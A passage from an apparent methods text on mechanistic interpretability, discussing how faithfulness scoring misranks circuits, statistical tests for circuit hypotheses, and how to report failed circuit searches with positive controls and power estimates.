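A search may reject a good circuit because of its scoring method. Most searches score circuits by faithfulness, which here means how closely a circuit's output matches the full model's. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this score identifies the better of two circuits of equal size. They measured each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts. They then counted how often it gave the full model's answer on 100 other prompts, with replacement activations from other inputs. (On one task they counted correct answers instead.) A pair is misranked if the circuit with higher faithfulness does worse on the second test.

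Among circuits that four common search methods found in pretrained language models, 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs were misranked, depending on the method. These figures probably overstate the practical problem, because the higher-scoring circuit in a misranked pair gave the right answers only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points less often on average. Many of these pairs are close to ties, and new test prompts could reverse their order.

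Faithfulness scores misranked circuits much more often with zero ablation, which replaces activations with zeros. Geng and colleagues made random changes to a published circuit for a task where the model must complete a year later than one given in the prompt, then compared the results. Faithfulness misranked 4.4 percent of pairs when the replacement activations came from other prompts, and 53.4 percent when they were zeros, with an average loss of 25.5 points. In one InterpBench network, faithfulness with zero ablation misranked 71.7 percent of the comparisons between the known mechanism and an altered version of it. A search that relied on this score could consider the correct mechanism and still discard it.

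Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to the unusual inputs that a circuit receives when the activations outside it are replaced. For 100 misranked pairs, they restored some of the full model's activations outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, at least one restoration corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. Since they tried up to 50 restorations per pair, some corrections may be due to chance. Applying the same procedure to correctly ranked pairs would show how often it reverses a correct ranking.

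The choice of threshold can also cause a search to fail. On a Python documentation completion task, the published circuit matched the full model's answer on 34 percent of test prompts, and circuits of the same size found by the four methods averaged 28 to 37 percent. A researcher who required 85 percent would probably have reported that no circuit of this size exists. The failed search would not show whether the published circuit is missing parts or the replacement activations are disrupting it.

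### Statistical tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three common requirements for a circuit into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the prompts.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the score of the remaining network should be statistically independent of the full model's score.
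- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a randomly added path.

Two circuits in compiled programs passed all three tests. Of the two circuits from small transformers, the one for continuing repeated sequences passed the independence and minimality tests, and the one for Python documentation passed only minimality. The two circuits from GPT-2 small, for IOI and for comparing years, failed all three. Removing about 20 percent of the edges from the IOI circuit, or about half from the year-comparison circuit, reduced faithfulness only a little.

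A circuit can fail these tests and still be better than chance. The IOI circuit failed, but it was more faithful than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's edges. The standard is demanding, and an incomplete circuit could fail it even if the behavior were localized in a slightly different set of edges.

Passing is harder to interpret. A circuit passes each test when the data don't show a violation, so a bad circuit can pass if there are too few prompts. Suppose the full model outperforms a circuit on 75 percent of prompts. The equivalence test allows anything between 40 and 60 percent, so this circuit should fail. At a 5 percent significance level, it would pass about 77 percent of the time with 20 prompts and almost never with 200. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real violation.

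Later work deals with uncertainty from the search itself. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit as an estimate that depends on the sampled prompts and search settings as well as the model, and notes that researchers rarely report its uncertainty. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) provides error bounds that remain valid when a researcher checks interim results and changes the hypothesis. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) repeats its whole selection procedure on data with exchanged labels to measure how good a result selection can produce by chance. It cautions that a circuit can beat this baseline without being minimal or unique.

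A stable result can also be wrong, because a method that misses the same backup every time will give consistent results. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a procedure for finding circuits in image classifiers. The circuits it found overlapped by 97.3 percent on average when the random seed changed, a large improvement over methods whose circuits vary from run to run.

### Reporting a failed search

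A researcher should fix the unit, the maximum size and the success threshold before the search begins. Otherwise, someone who finds a circuit with 8 percent of a model's edges can call the search either a success or a failure. Other choices in the analysis can also change the result. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared pairs of defensible analyses that returned circuits of the same size. The two analyses disagreed 27 percent of the time about which broad band of layers was responsible. Random circuits disagreed 38 percent of the time, so the analyses did find something, but a researcher free to choose among them would still have considerable influence over the answer.

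The data used to select a location should be separate from the data used to test it. The authority-hint study's only positive result, for example, disappeared on new cases. Searches for a backup after removing the first circuit also need separate data, and they often produce null results too.

The report should include a positive control, in which the researcher runs the complete search on networks with planted mechanisms. These networks should resemble the one under study, and some of the mechanisms should exist in two copies or have parts that work only together. The number of trials matters because a search that finds 20 planted mechanisms out of 20 could still have a true miss rate as high as 14 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

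The planted effect should also be as weak as the one the researcher hopes to rule out. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study of emotional responses to sound, includes an analysis that passed its positive controls and found no effect in individuals. But with 30 trials per person, the analysis could not have detected any plausible effect.

Finally, the researcher should say how large a mechanism the search rules out. For the strength of an effect, this means reporting the smallest difference the test would probably detect. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), a study of AI agents that use software tools, does this for its null results. The observed differences in its control studies were below 3 percentage points, but the smallest differences the tests could reliably detect were about 17 to 23 points. The paper therefore does not claim that the conditions were equivalent.

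A rough calculation for the authority-hint scan gives an example of such a statement. Suppose the restoration scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 in both groups. With 33 cases in each, a test of one site chosen in advance would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.28, or more than a quarter of the clean margin. After correcting for 144 sites, the difference would have to be about 0.44 for the same chance of detection. The corrected test could therefore miss a single site that restored a third of the margin, as well as many sites with smaller effects.

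An exhaustive search gives the clearest lower bound on the number of units a behavior needs. If no set of up to three units is sufficient, the smallest sufficient set has at least four. The number of sets to test rises quickly with their size, as 144 sites form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. A greedy search tests fewer sets but can miss a small one that works, so it supports a bound only to the extent that it found planted sets of that size. Even a firm lower bound of four units does not show that a behavior needs hundreds.
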